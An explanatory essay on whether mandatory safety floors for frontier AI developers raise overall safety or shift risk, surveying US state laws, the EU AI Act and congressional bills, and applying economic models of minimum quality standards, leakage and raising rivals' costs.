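# Do mandatory safety floors for AI developers raise overall safety or shift risk elsewhere?

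## What a safety floor for AI developers is and which ones exist

A safety floor is a legal minimum of safety that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) must meet to build, release or keep offering a model. Economists call this kind of rule a minimum quality standard, and governments have long set them for cars, drugs and nurseries. AI safety floors apply mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The usual argument for a floor is that much of the harm from a dangerous model would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people who neither made the model nor bought access to it. Developers and buyers therefore have too little reason to prevent it.

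A safety floor can make the firms it covers safer without lowering total risk. Some firms may take more care, but others may give up, do the work where the rule doesn't apply, or pass the required test and change nothing else. The net effect depends on how much of each happens.

### Licensing, certification, disclosure and liability

Licensing is a floor that officials enforce in advance, by prohibiting an activity or a release until they approve it. Under an ordinary floor, the developer releases the model without waiting for approval, and the state must then find and prove a breach. A 2023 proposal from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal shows what a license might require. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and maintain risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and a program for reporting adverse incidents.

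Voluntary certification sets no minimum, because uncertified products stay on sale. A certifier checks a product against a standard only if the maker applies, and a firm that knows it would fail doesn't apply. Certification can still help a careful firm show buyers that it is careful.

A disclosure duty requires a firm to tell the public or the government something about its safety, however safe or unsafe the firm is. For example, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports a Senate proposal under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. The difference between a disclosure duty and a safety floor can be small. A duty to publish whatever safety plan a company has only requires disclosure, but a duty to have a plan and follow it is a low safety floor.

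Liability, unlike a safety floor, makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability leaves the firm free to choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when regulators know less than the firm does. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt it. Liability can also help enforce other rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would give consequences to the other obligations in the regulatory blueprint OpenAI published in June, but that the blueprint states liability only as a principle.

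### Inputs, process and outcomes

A floor can apply to inputs, process or outcomes. An input floor might require a developer to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. An inspector could roughly check this from the developer's accounts, but the research might be poor, and the developer could count loosely related work as safety research. None of the laws described below contains such a rule.

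Process floors require developers to take certain steps, such as running specified tests, hiring an auditor, or writing a plan and following it. Nearly all current legal requirements are of this kind. The steps are easy to verify, but their value depends on whether they catch real dangers.

An outcome floor would set a maximum level of risk, such as a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. This comes closest to what people care about, but it is very hard to check. By a statistical rule of thumb, if no accident occurs in *n* trials, one can be 95 percent confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as test results and arguments about safeguards, so the outcome floor would in practice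 become a process floor with a numerical target.

### The laws on the books

Three American states have frontier AI laws, all built on one template. California enacted the first, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose duties start in January 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the act as harmonizing directly with California's rules. Illinois's governor signed the third law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on July 6, 2026.

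All three rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Ten thousand chips each doing 10^15 operations a second would need about four months to reach that total.

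A revenue test then separates "large frontier developers" from the rest. California sets the threshold at $500 million a year, and the other two states follow its definitions closely. The heavier duties fall only on the large developers. In California every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, but only a large one must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A young company with investors' money but few customers could therefore train a frontier model and have far fewer duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft known as the Great American AI Act would go further and not count a firm as a frontier developer at all unless its gross revenue exceeded $50 million.

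"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these statutes. California's definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a slow accumulation of smaller harms doesn't count. The statutes also limit how the harm can arise. For Illinois, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) lists help with weapons, autonomous attacks and a model's escape from its developer's control.

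Illinois went beyond the template by requiring large developers to submit to a yearly audit by an independent third party. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but according to the NYU center, the state dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that the Illinois law has stronger channels for internal whistleblowers and bars local governments from regulating AI themselves.

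These floors are low, since none of the three laws sets a level of danger above which a model may not be sold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that they center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities law, which makes a company describe its risks and leaves investors to judge them. Even the Illinois auditor checks a company against its own framework. A developer can therefore pass in full with modest promises or fail on a detail of demanding ones, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend modest promises.

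Bailey regards mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A coalition of advocacy groups took the opposite view in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which said that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards and that the government, not the companies, should set those standards. Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions, one about how quickly rules can change and the other about who should set them. A written rule requiring a particular test for biological weapons knowledge could be out of date within a year, but that is a stronger argument for letting an agency update the rule quickly than for letting each developer write its own.

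The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the company has promised to do these things. They are mostly duties to follow a process, and the Act doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

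The penalties differ more than the duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's power to impose them was scheduled to begin on August 2, 2026. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that no state has under the three American laws.

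Laws with small penalties can still have wide influence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that California, New York and Illinois may set a national standard in practice, because many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common rule wherever their customers live. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists bills in two other states, Michigan and Massachusetts, among the signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

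### Stronger proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it and has passed none. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

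The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Its original version, from July, used the states' 10^26 threshold, counting both the first training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). That version would have required covered firms to register, publish a framework and undergo annual audits by government-licensed organizations, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and, by Transformer's reading, contains no binding federal safety standards. It is closer to a federal version of the Illinois law with emergency orders added.

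The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have the government write the standards. It would also place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, including deployment purely for internal use. Covering internal use would close a large gap, because a developer can run a powerful model on its own research for months without releasing it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much goes into developing them, which would be a ceiling rather than a floor like the other rules. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest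 problem.

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the verification. In a sense, this practice already exists without a statute, though without the written criteria a licensing law would provide. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview in mid-2026 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

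Any such evaluation requirement depends on the people who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would bind only as far as CAISI can keep up with releases. It added that, with about five frontier labs to cover, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That favors the SAFE AI approach over the other two, provided Congress pays for it.

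In this debate, "floor" can also mean a federal minimum that states may exceed with stronger protections. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) uses the word this way when it calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have overridden them, while also imposing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

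### Four things a floor might do

A safety floor may shift some business toward careful developers. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly pays little to comply, but a rival that skipped the tests has to start paying for them and so loses some of its price advantage.

Safety floors may entrench incumbents, because many compliance costs do not grow with the size of the firm. A $5 million audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.025 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. Economists dispute who benefits, and the effect on safety could go either way. A few large firms are easier to inspect, but an entrant kept out of the market might have been the most careful developer.

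Work may also move to developers the rule does not cover. They may be abroad, below a threshold, or anonymous users altering an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This is displacement, which economists also call leakage. It can also happen within a single company if a rule applies only to public release and the company moves its riskiest uses in-house.

Finally, a firm can publish the required plan and pass the audit without becoming any safer. A single law could easily have all four effects, rewarding one careful firm, discouraging a start-up, pushing some work abroad and producing paperwork that does not improve safety.

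### Counting total risk

These effects can be compared by how much each changes total risk. Total risk is the amount of AI development and use (*activity*) times the expected harm per unit of activity (*hazard*), summed over covered and uncovered developers.

In an example with invented numbers, covered developers account for 80 units of activity at a hazard of 1 per unit, and uncovered developers account for 20 units at a hazard of 2. Total risk is 80 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 120. A floor then cuts the covered hazard to 0.7. If no activity moves between the two groups, total risk falls by one fifth, to 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 2 = 96.

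Now let some covered activity move out of reach and take on the uncovered hazard. Each unit that moves goes from 0.7 to 2 and so adds 1.3 to the total. The floor saved 24, so the gain is gone once 24 / 1.3, or about 18.5 units, have moved. That is about 23 percent of the original 80. In general:

break-even share = (old covered hazard − new covered hazard) / (uncovered hazard − new covered hazard)

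which here is (1 − 0.7) / (2 − 0.7). The amount of uncovered activity at the start does not appear in the formula. A large unregulated sector limits how much good a floor can do overall, but it does not by itself make the floor easier to undo. What matters is how much worse the destination is, and how much safer the floor really made the firms that stayed.

| Covered hazard after the floor (1 before) | Uncovered hazard | Share that must move to cancel the gain |
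|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 100% |

The third row covers firms that only appear to comply. If they seem to have reached 0.7 but have really reached only 0.95, moving a twentieth of the work to uncovered developers cancels the benefit. In the last row, uncovered developers are no more dangerous than covered ones were before the law, so the benefit disappears completely only if all the work moves to them.

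The formula assumes that work which moves becomes as hazardous as the work already done in its new location. A careful laboratory that relocates might keep its habits, which would raise the break-even share. The formula also assumes that uncovered developers behave as before. If they copy the large firms' published frameworks and their hazard drops from 2 to 1.8, total risk falls by another 4 units. If they cut corners to catch up, total risk rises. Activity that stops altogether also lowers the total, but the formula doesn't count the useful things that activity would have produced. Hazards may also not simply add up, because one reckless developer with a very capable model could matter more than all the others together.

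## Theory: how a floor changes what careful and careless firms do

Since the 1970s economists have studied minimum quality standards with small mathematical models, in which firms choose how good a product to make and buyers choose which to buy. In some models a floor makes the most careful firm more careful, and in others less. The difference comes mostly from a few assumptions about buyers, costs and competition, which one can compare with the AI industry.

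### Why markets supply too little safety

One reason is that buyers often can't judge safety before they buy. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how this can stop trade altogether. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But only owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1, the owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5, and a buyer will pay only 0.75 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars better than 0.75 keep theirs too, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. Whatever the price, the cars on offer are worth less than that to buyers, so nobody sells anything. Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licensing.

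The other reason is the externality. A bank that buys an AI coding agent would pay little to stop the same model from helping a stranger make a pathogen, even if it could measure the danger perfectly. A trustworthy safety label can therefore fix Akerlof's problem, by helping buyers who want safety for themselves, without fixing the externality. To reduce harm to outsiders, someone has to make the developer either take precautions or pay for the damage.

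### Why liability may not be enough

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, weighs the main advantage of liability, firms' better knowledge of their own risks, against two weaknesses: a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm, and its victims may never sue. (The fourth consideration on Shavell's list is administrative cost.)

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into mathematics. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants the firm to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm with assets *y*, facing a probability *q* that its victims sue, minimizes

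*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

A firm with $10 billion in assets whose model could do $1 trillion of damage will behave as if the damage were $10 billion, a hundredth of the true figure, even if a lawsuit is certain. How much this reduces its spending on care depends on how well that spending prevents accidents. If doubling the spending halves the chance of an accident, the best level of spending grows with the square root of the harm, so the firm will spend a tenth of what it should. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that firms as well as individuals can owe more than their assets and insurance will cover.

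A floor avoids this problem because a firm must take the required care regardless of its assets. In Shavell's model, though, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one level of care for all of them. The best single level suits a firm of average danger, so the safest firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

Combining a safety floor with liability often works better than using either alone. The regulator can then set the floor lower than it otherwise would, because fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms above it. Rearranging Shavell's algebra shows that this works whenever the most dangerous firm expects to pay more after an accident than the harm an average firm's accident would do. A developer that owns $50 billion and faces an 80 percent chance of a successful suit expects to pay up to $40 billion, which is enough if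 an average firm's accident would do $10 billion of harm. If every firm's accident would do $500 billion of harm, liability adds nothing and the floor has to be as strict as if nobody could sue. A modest floor combined with liability is therefore a sensible policy for ordinary harms, such as leaked data, but a poor one for the catastrophes that the frontier AI laws are about.

Firms may also misjudge their own risks. An extension of the model assumes that the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms don't. A floor can then make firms that underestimate the danger take more care. For a new technology, this could matter as much as limited assets do.

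### A floor that brings good sellers back

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland asked whether a floor could repair a market like Akerlof's. The blog Healthcare Economist sets out his model equation by equation. The model has many small sellers, such as doctors, who each take the market price as given. Each seller's quality is fixed, and qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller of quality *q* could earn *R*(*q*) in another occupation, and better sellers could earn more.

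Buyers can't tell sellers apart, so everyone charges the same price. Sellers stay as long as the price is at least what they could earn elsewhere. If the best seller who stays has quality *q*′, the qualities on offer run from 0 to *q*′ and average *q*′/2. The price buyers will pay depends on this average and on how many units are for sale. The market settles where that price is just enough to keep the seller at *q*′, and all better sellers have left.

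A floor *L* removes sellers whose quality is below *L*. Average quality rises to (*q*′ + *L*)/2, so buyers will pay more, and the higher price brings back some of the better sellers. The table shows an invented example in which buyers will pay 0.3 + 1.5 × average quality − 0.5 × units sold, and *R*(*q*) = *q*. Net benefit is what the services are worth to buyers minus what the sellers give up by providing them.

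| Floor | Qualities on sale | Units sold | Average quality | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A floor of 0.10 removes the worst sellers but increases the number of services on sale. By 0.36, the best sellers have all returned, and raising the floor further only removes sellers whose work was worth having. At 0.90, the market is worse than with no floor.

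Leland concludes that a floor helps most where buyers care strongly about quality, where demand doesn't fall much as prices rise, and where extra quality costs little to provide. An industry setting its own standard, Leland finds, would tend to set it too high. Leland acknowledges that certification would probably do better than a floor, since it informs buyers without taking anything off the market. That preference makes sense in a model where all the harm falls on the buyer, but it doesn't carry over to harm that falls on outsiders.

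Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, disputes the assumption that better sellers have better alternatives. If the best sellers have the least to gain from leaving, a falling price drives out the worst ones first. Quality is then not generally too low, and a floor is not always desirable. Metzger agrees with Leland that the lemons problem is widespread, but denies that it justifies a licensing rule by itself.

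Leland's assumption fits AI if careful developers are the ones that would quit. A laboratory fits this description if its staff could easily find other work and would rather close than release something dangerous. But the more careful developers may also be the more skilled. A very capable laboratory may find testing cheap and have an excellent product to sell, so it would be the last to leave. Metzger's paper shows that a minimum on an activity that improves quality, such as education, may or may not be worth having, even when the activity helps to separate able suppliers from the rest. Process floors such as required testing of AI models are minimums of this kind.

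### Reputation, and what a floor does to its price

In Leland's model, sellers cannot change their quality, so the floor works only by changing who is in the market. AI developers, however, can choose how careful to be. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, studies firms that choose their quality each period and whose buyers learn it only after buying.

A firm with a good name always has the option of cheating. It can make the cheapest legal product, sell it once at the high price, and leave. To keep the firm honest, the price of a good product has to exceed its cost by enough that the future profits are worth more than one quick gain. Let *c*(*q*) be the cost of quality *q*, *q*₀ the lowest quality that is legal, and *r* the interest rate per period. Cheating earns *p*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀) once, while staying honest earns *p*(*q*) − *c*(*q*) in every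 period. Setting the two equal in present value gives

*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r* × [*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)].

The second term is the premium for trustworthiness. A new honest firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn that they are good. The premium it earns afterwards only makes up for those early losses, so the firm breaks even over its whole life.

Suppose a careful product costs $100 to make, the worst legal product costs $40, and *r* is 0.25. The premium is $15, so the careful product sells for $115. If a floor raises the cost of the worst legal product to $80, cheating saves only $20 and the premium falls to $5. The price of the careful product then drops to $105, even though no one has inspected the careful firms.

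The premium grows when buyers struggle to judge quality even after purchase, and Shapiro's example is safety features. If buyers have only a 1 in 10 chance per period of noticing the true quality, *r* in the formula becomes ten times as large, which raises the premium in the numerical example to $150 without the floor and $50 with it. Many buyers won't pay $250 for something that costs $100 to make, so when buyers can barely observe safety, reputation alone produces very little of it and a floor makes a much larger difference.

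People who wanted the cheap product lose because they can no longer buy it. Shapiro, in the version published in 1983, finds that the best floor generally excludes products some consumers would like to buy. Established careful firms also lose. A good name is worth (1 + *r*) times the cost saving from cheating, which in the first example is $75 per unit of sales per period before the floor and $25 after it. These firms spent money building a reputation, and the law gives every other firm part of that reputation for free.

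In Shapiro's model no firm cheats, because prices adjust until cheating is unprofitable. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, let costs jump unpredictably after a firm has paid to set up for high quality, so in each period some firms with good reputations sell a low-quality product at the high-quality price. Buyers know how common this is but not which firms are doing it. A floor can then either raise or lower the price of high quality, and Panzar and Savage conclude that only evidence can settle which. AI looks closer to this model, since an unexpectedly expensive training run or a rival's sudden release could tempt a developer with a good record to cut its testing short.

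### Two firms that compete on quality and price

In the models of Akerlof, Leland and Shapiro, there are so many sellers that none reacts to any other. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they watch each other closely. The best-known analysis of such a market is Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). In its model, two firms first choose their quality levels and pay for them, then compete on price. Buyers see quality perfectly.

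In a standard numerical version, each person buys at most one unit and has a taste for quality, *t*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. Buying quality *s* at price *p* gives a person a benefit of *ts* − *p*. Developing quality *s* costs a firm *s*²/2, after which each unit costs nothing to supply, roughly as with software. The better firm sells quality *s*₁ at price *p*₁, and the weaker firm sells quality *s*₂ at price *p*₂.

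A person is indifferent between the two products when *t* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂), and indifferent between the weaker product and nothing when *t* = *p*₂/*s*₂. People above the first value buy from the better firm, and those between the two values buy from the weaker one. When each firm picks its best price given the other's, the result is

*p*₁ = 2*s*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(4*s*₁ − *s*₂) and *p*₂ = *s*₂(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(4*s*₁ − *s*₂).

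Both prices contain the gap *s*₁ − *s*₂. If the products were equally good, buyers would take the cheaper one and the firms would undercut each other until prices fell to zero. Firms therefore want their products to differ in quality, and one settles for a low-quality product even though it could afford to make a better one.

Next come the qualities. Each firm raises its quality until a little more would cost as much as it earns. After some algebra, the condition for the better firm is

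4(4*s*₁² − 3*s*₁*s*₂ + 2*s*₂²) = (4*s*₁ − *s*₂)³,

and for the weaker firm it is

*s*₁²(4*s*₁ − 7*s*₂) = *s*₂(4*s*₁ − *s*₂)³.

Solving the two firms' conditions together gives *s*₁ ≈ 0.253 and *s*₂ ≈ 0.048. A floor of 0.06 replaces the weaker firm's condition with *s*₂ = 0.06, and the better firm's condition then gives *s*₁ ≈ 0.255.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Better firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.255 |
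| Weaker firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Better firm's price | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| Weaker firm's price | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| People buying from the better firm | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| People buying from the weaker firm | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| People buying from either | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0225 |
| Weaker firm's profit | 0.00153 | 0.00144 |

The better firm was already well above the floor, but it improves too. The weaker firm's quality is now closer to its own, which intensifies price competition, so the better firm raises its quality to restore some of the gap. It recovers only about a sixth of the lost gap because each further improvement costs more than the last. Its price falls by almost 4 percent, its sales rise by just over 1 percent, its development bill grows, and its profit falls by 8 percent. The weaker firm's price rises, but by less than its quality, and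 its profit falls by 6 percent.

Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, writes that the weaker firm in Ronnen's model gains from a floor because the law commits it to a quality it could not credibly have promised. This is true only of very small increases, and with these numbers the gain disappears once the floor passes about 0.0485.

Buyers gain roughly 8 percent in total, and buyers and firms together gain about 2 percent. The careful firm does not benefit, though. It sells exactly twice as many units as its rival with or without the floor, so its market share stays at two thirds. This counts against the hope that a floor shifts business toward careful developers, at least where buyers could already see who was careful. The careful firm does profit if the floor drives its rival out, which happens here at a quality of around 0.096,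 twice what the rival would have chosen without a floor. As a monopolist, it then lowers its own quality to 0.25 and serves only half the population.

### More buyers can mean more harm

Ronnen argues that the case for a floor is even stronger when using high-quality products benefits other people, as with safety products. Each additional person who buys a smoke alarm makes the neighbors safer too. An AI model that might do harm is different, because each additional user can add to the danger.

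In the numerical example, the floor raises average quality by about 3 percent and the number of buyers by about 1 percent. The effect on total harm depends on how quickly harm per user falls as quality rises. If expected harm per user is 1 − *s*, the floor *increases* total harm by about half a percent, because the increase in users outweighs the small drop in harm per user. If harm per user is proportional to 1/*s*, so that doubling quality halves the harm, total harm falls by about 13 percent. All of that fall occurs at the weaker firm, while harm at the better firm rises slightly because it has more users. Both formulas are invented, but the first shows that a floor can raise total risk even when it makes every product safer.

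Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, describes the same effect in a model of pollution by Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero. In the model, an emissions standard makes each unit cleaner but also increases competition, so firms produce more and total pollution can rise.

### What changes the result

In Ronnen's model, firms can cut their prices at any moment. In other industries, firms must first commit to a quantity, and the price then settles at the level that sells it. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that in this case a mild floor always lowers total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and firms.

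With the same buyers and development costs, two firms that choose quantities start with qualities of about 0.252 and 0.090. A floor of 0.10 again raises the better firm's quality, but by only about 0.0004. This time fewer people buy, 72.3 percent instead of 72.5, because firms that have committed to their quantities don't start a price war when a rival's quality gets closer to their own. Profits fall by 7 percent at the better firm and 1 percent at the weaker one, and buyers gain less than the firms lose.

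Valletti's measure of welfare, however, excludes outsiders. Total harm to them falls in this example, by about 1 percent under the first harm formula above and 6 percent under the second. Floors can reduce harm to outsiders more in a model where they lower welfare within the market than in one where they raise it.

In Ronnen's model, firms pay for quality once, during development, whereas in Crampes and Hollander's *Duopoly and quality standards* (1995), higher quality raises the cost of every unit sold. Garella reports that a mild floor still raises both firms' quality and total welfare in the 1995 model, though the higher-quality firm's profit falls. Economists nonetheless sometimes cite the paper as a contrast to Ronnen. In Crampes and Hollander's model, unlike Ronnen's, everyone buys from one firm or the other, so a floor can't bring in new users, and better products reduce harm per person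 without changing the number of people.

Adding a third firm weakens Ronnen's conclusion more. In Scarpa's 1998 model, three firms compete on price, and a floor pushes the lowest-quality firm up toward the middle one. Pezzino explains that the middle firm then raises its own quality to get away from the firm below, even though this brings it closer to the firm above. The top firm faces stronger price competition, which makes the highest quality less profitable, so it *lowers* its quality. Average quality falls. In Pezzino's own model, three firms choose quantities instead of prices. The top firm raises its quality by about a hundredth of the increase in the floor, and average quality rises. Total welfare falls in both models.

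A floor can also lead the best firm to lower its quality when products differ in kind as well as quality. In Garella's model, some people prefer one brand for reasons other than quality, everyone buys, and one firm is better at improving its product than the other. Improving quality is again a development cost, so the return on it is proportional to the number of customers. A floor makes the weaker product more attractive and draws customers away from the better firm, which then has less reason to spend on quality.

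Suppose brand preference is weak (*t* = 0.25 in Garella's notation) and quality costs the weaker firm 20 percent more. Without a floor, the better firm chooses quality of 0.467 and serves 70 percent of buyers, while the weaker firm chooses 0.167. A floor of 0.2 cuts the better firm's quality to 0.44 and its share to 66 percent. Average quality, weighted by sales, falls from 0.377 to 0.358. With stronger brand preference, the average can rise instead. A fall is most likely when the better firm has a large market share, so the risk is greater in AI if the most careful developer is also one of the biggest.

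### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Ronnen and later papers mostly assume that buyers can see quality and will pay for it. That may be reasonable for the kinds of AI safety that protect the customer, such as not leaking the customer's files. Even there, Shapiro's model often fits better, because customers may need months to find out how good the protection is. The assumption is poor for protection against catastrophes, because customers can hardly measure the risk and most of the benefit would go to other people.

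Where customers pay nothing extra for a kind of safety, the reactions in Ronnen's model don't occur. A developer well above the floor doesn't need to move up to stay different, since buyers never rewarded the difference. Nor does it cut back for the reasons Scarpa or Garella give. It still has its original reasons for being careful, perhaps fear of lawsuits or its founders' beliefs. The floor then acts mainly on the developers below it, and if they comply, the only gain in safety is the direct one.

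In this case, whether the careful developer wins customers depends on how its rivals' compliance costs change with use. If the law requires a $50 million round of tests before release, a careless rival pays once and has no particular reason to change its prices afterwards. The careful firm gains only if the expense drives the rival out of the market. If the law instead requires a monitoring system that checks every answer the model gives, the rival's cost per answer goes up and it will probably charge more. The argument that floors take away careless firms' price advantage therefore applies mostly to requirements whose costs grow with use. Current American laws mainly require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits, and those costs barely depend on use.

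The AI industry has features of both quantity and price competition. Developers order chips and data centers long in advance, which resembles committing to a quantity, but they can change the price of access overnight. When computing power is scarce, a floor is less likely to set off a price war and bring in more users. When developers have spare capacity, Ronnen's version fits better, and growth in use could cancel part of the safety gain.

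There are around five frontier developers, so results for exactly two firms deserve little weight. Their products also differ in kind, since some customers mainly want a programming tool and others want a companion or a search engine. This makes Scarpa's and Garella's warnings more relevant than Ronnen's reassurance for any safety that customers pay for. If a bank chooses a developer for its reliability, and the law makes every developer fairly reliable, the most reliable developer may well decide that excellent reliability is no longer profitable.

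Even a floor that every firm already passes can change behavior if buyers are unsure about quality. In Garella's example, buyers can only guess at a new firm's quality. The floor rules out the worst possibilities, so their estimate of the newcomer rises. The newcomer then improves its product, and the established firm cuts back on quality. A little-known AI company that can tell hospitals it complies with the same law as its famous competitors is in a similar position. When buyers are equally unsure about both firms, however, such a floor can lead both to improve.

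The models so far also treat the floor as given, although leading firms can influence it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, start from a two-firm market much like Ronnen's, where a floor raises both firms' quality and total welfare. They then let the higher-quality firm commit to its quality before the regulator sets the floor. By doing so, the firm gets a weaker standard, and welfare falls. AI developers published their own safety frameworks before any state required one, and the state laws now hold each large developer to the framework it writes.

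## Theory: who gains from a floor and whom it keeps out

The fixed costs of a safety floor could ruin a small developer but be trivial for a large one. If they were $20 million a year, they would equal 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. A start-up with no revenue would have to raise the whole sum from investors, who may put their money elsewhere. A floor can therefore protect established firms even if nobody designed it to. Economists have also studied firms that seek regulation for that protection.

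### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, study a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. If the dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs, they produce less and it can raise its price right away, even if none of them closes. Trying to ruin them with very low prices would instead mean losing money at once in the hope of profits later. The paper's examples of raising rivals' costs include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

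Suppose a rule adds *m* to the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the market price rises by

*m* × (1 − *s*)*e* / [(1 − *s*)*e* + *d*],

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and a 1 percent price rise makes rivals supply *e* percent more and buyers want *d* percent less. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With a 60 percent share, *e* = 2 and *d* = 1, the price rises by 44 cents for every dollar added to the rivals' costs. With a 90 percent share it rises by only 17 cents, because the rivals supply too little to affect the price much. A firm that already dominates therefore gains less from burdening the rivals it has, and may care more about new ones.

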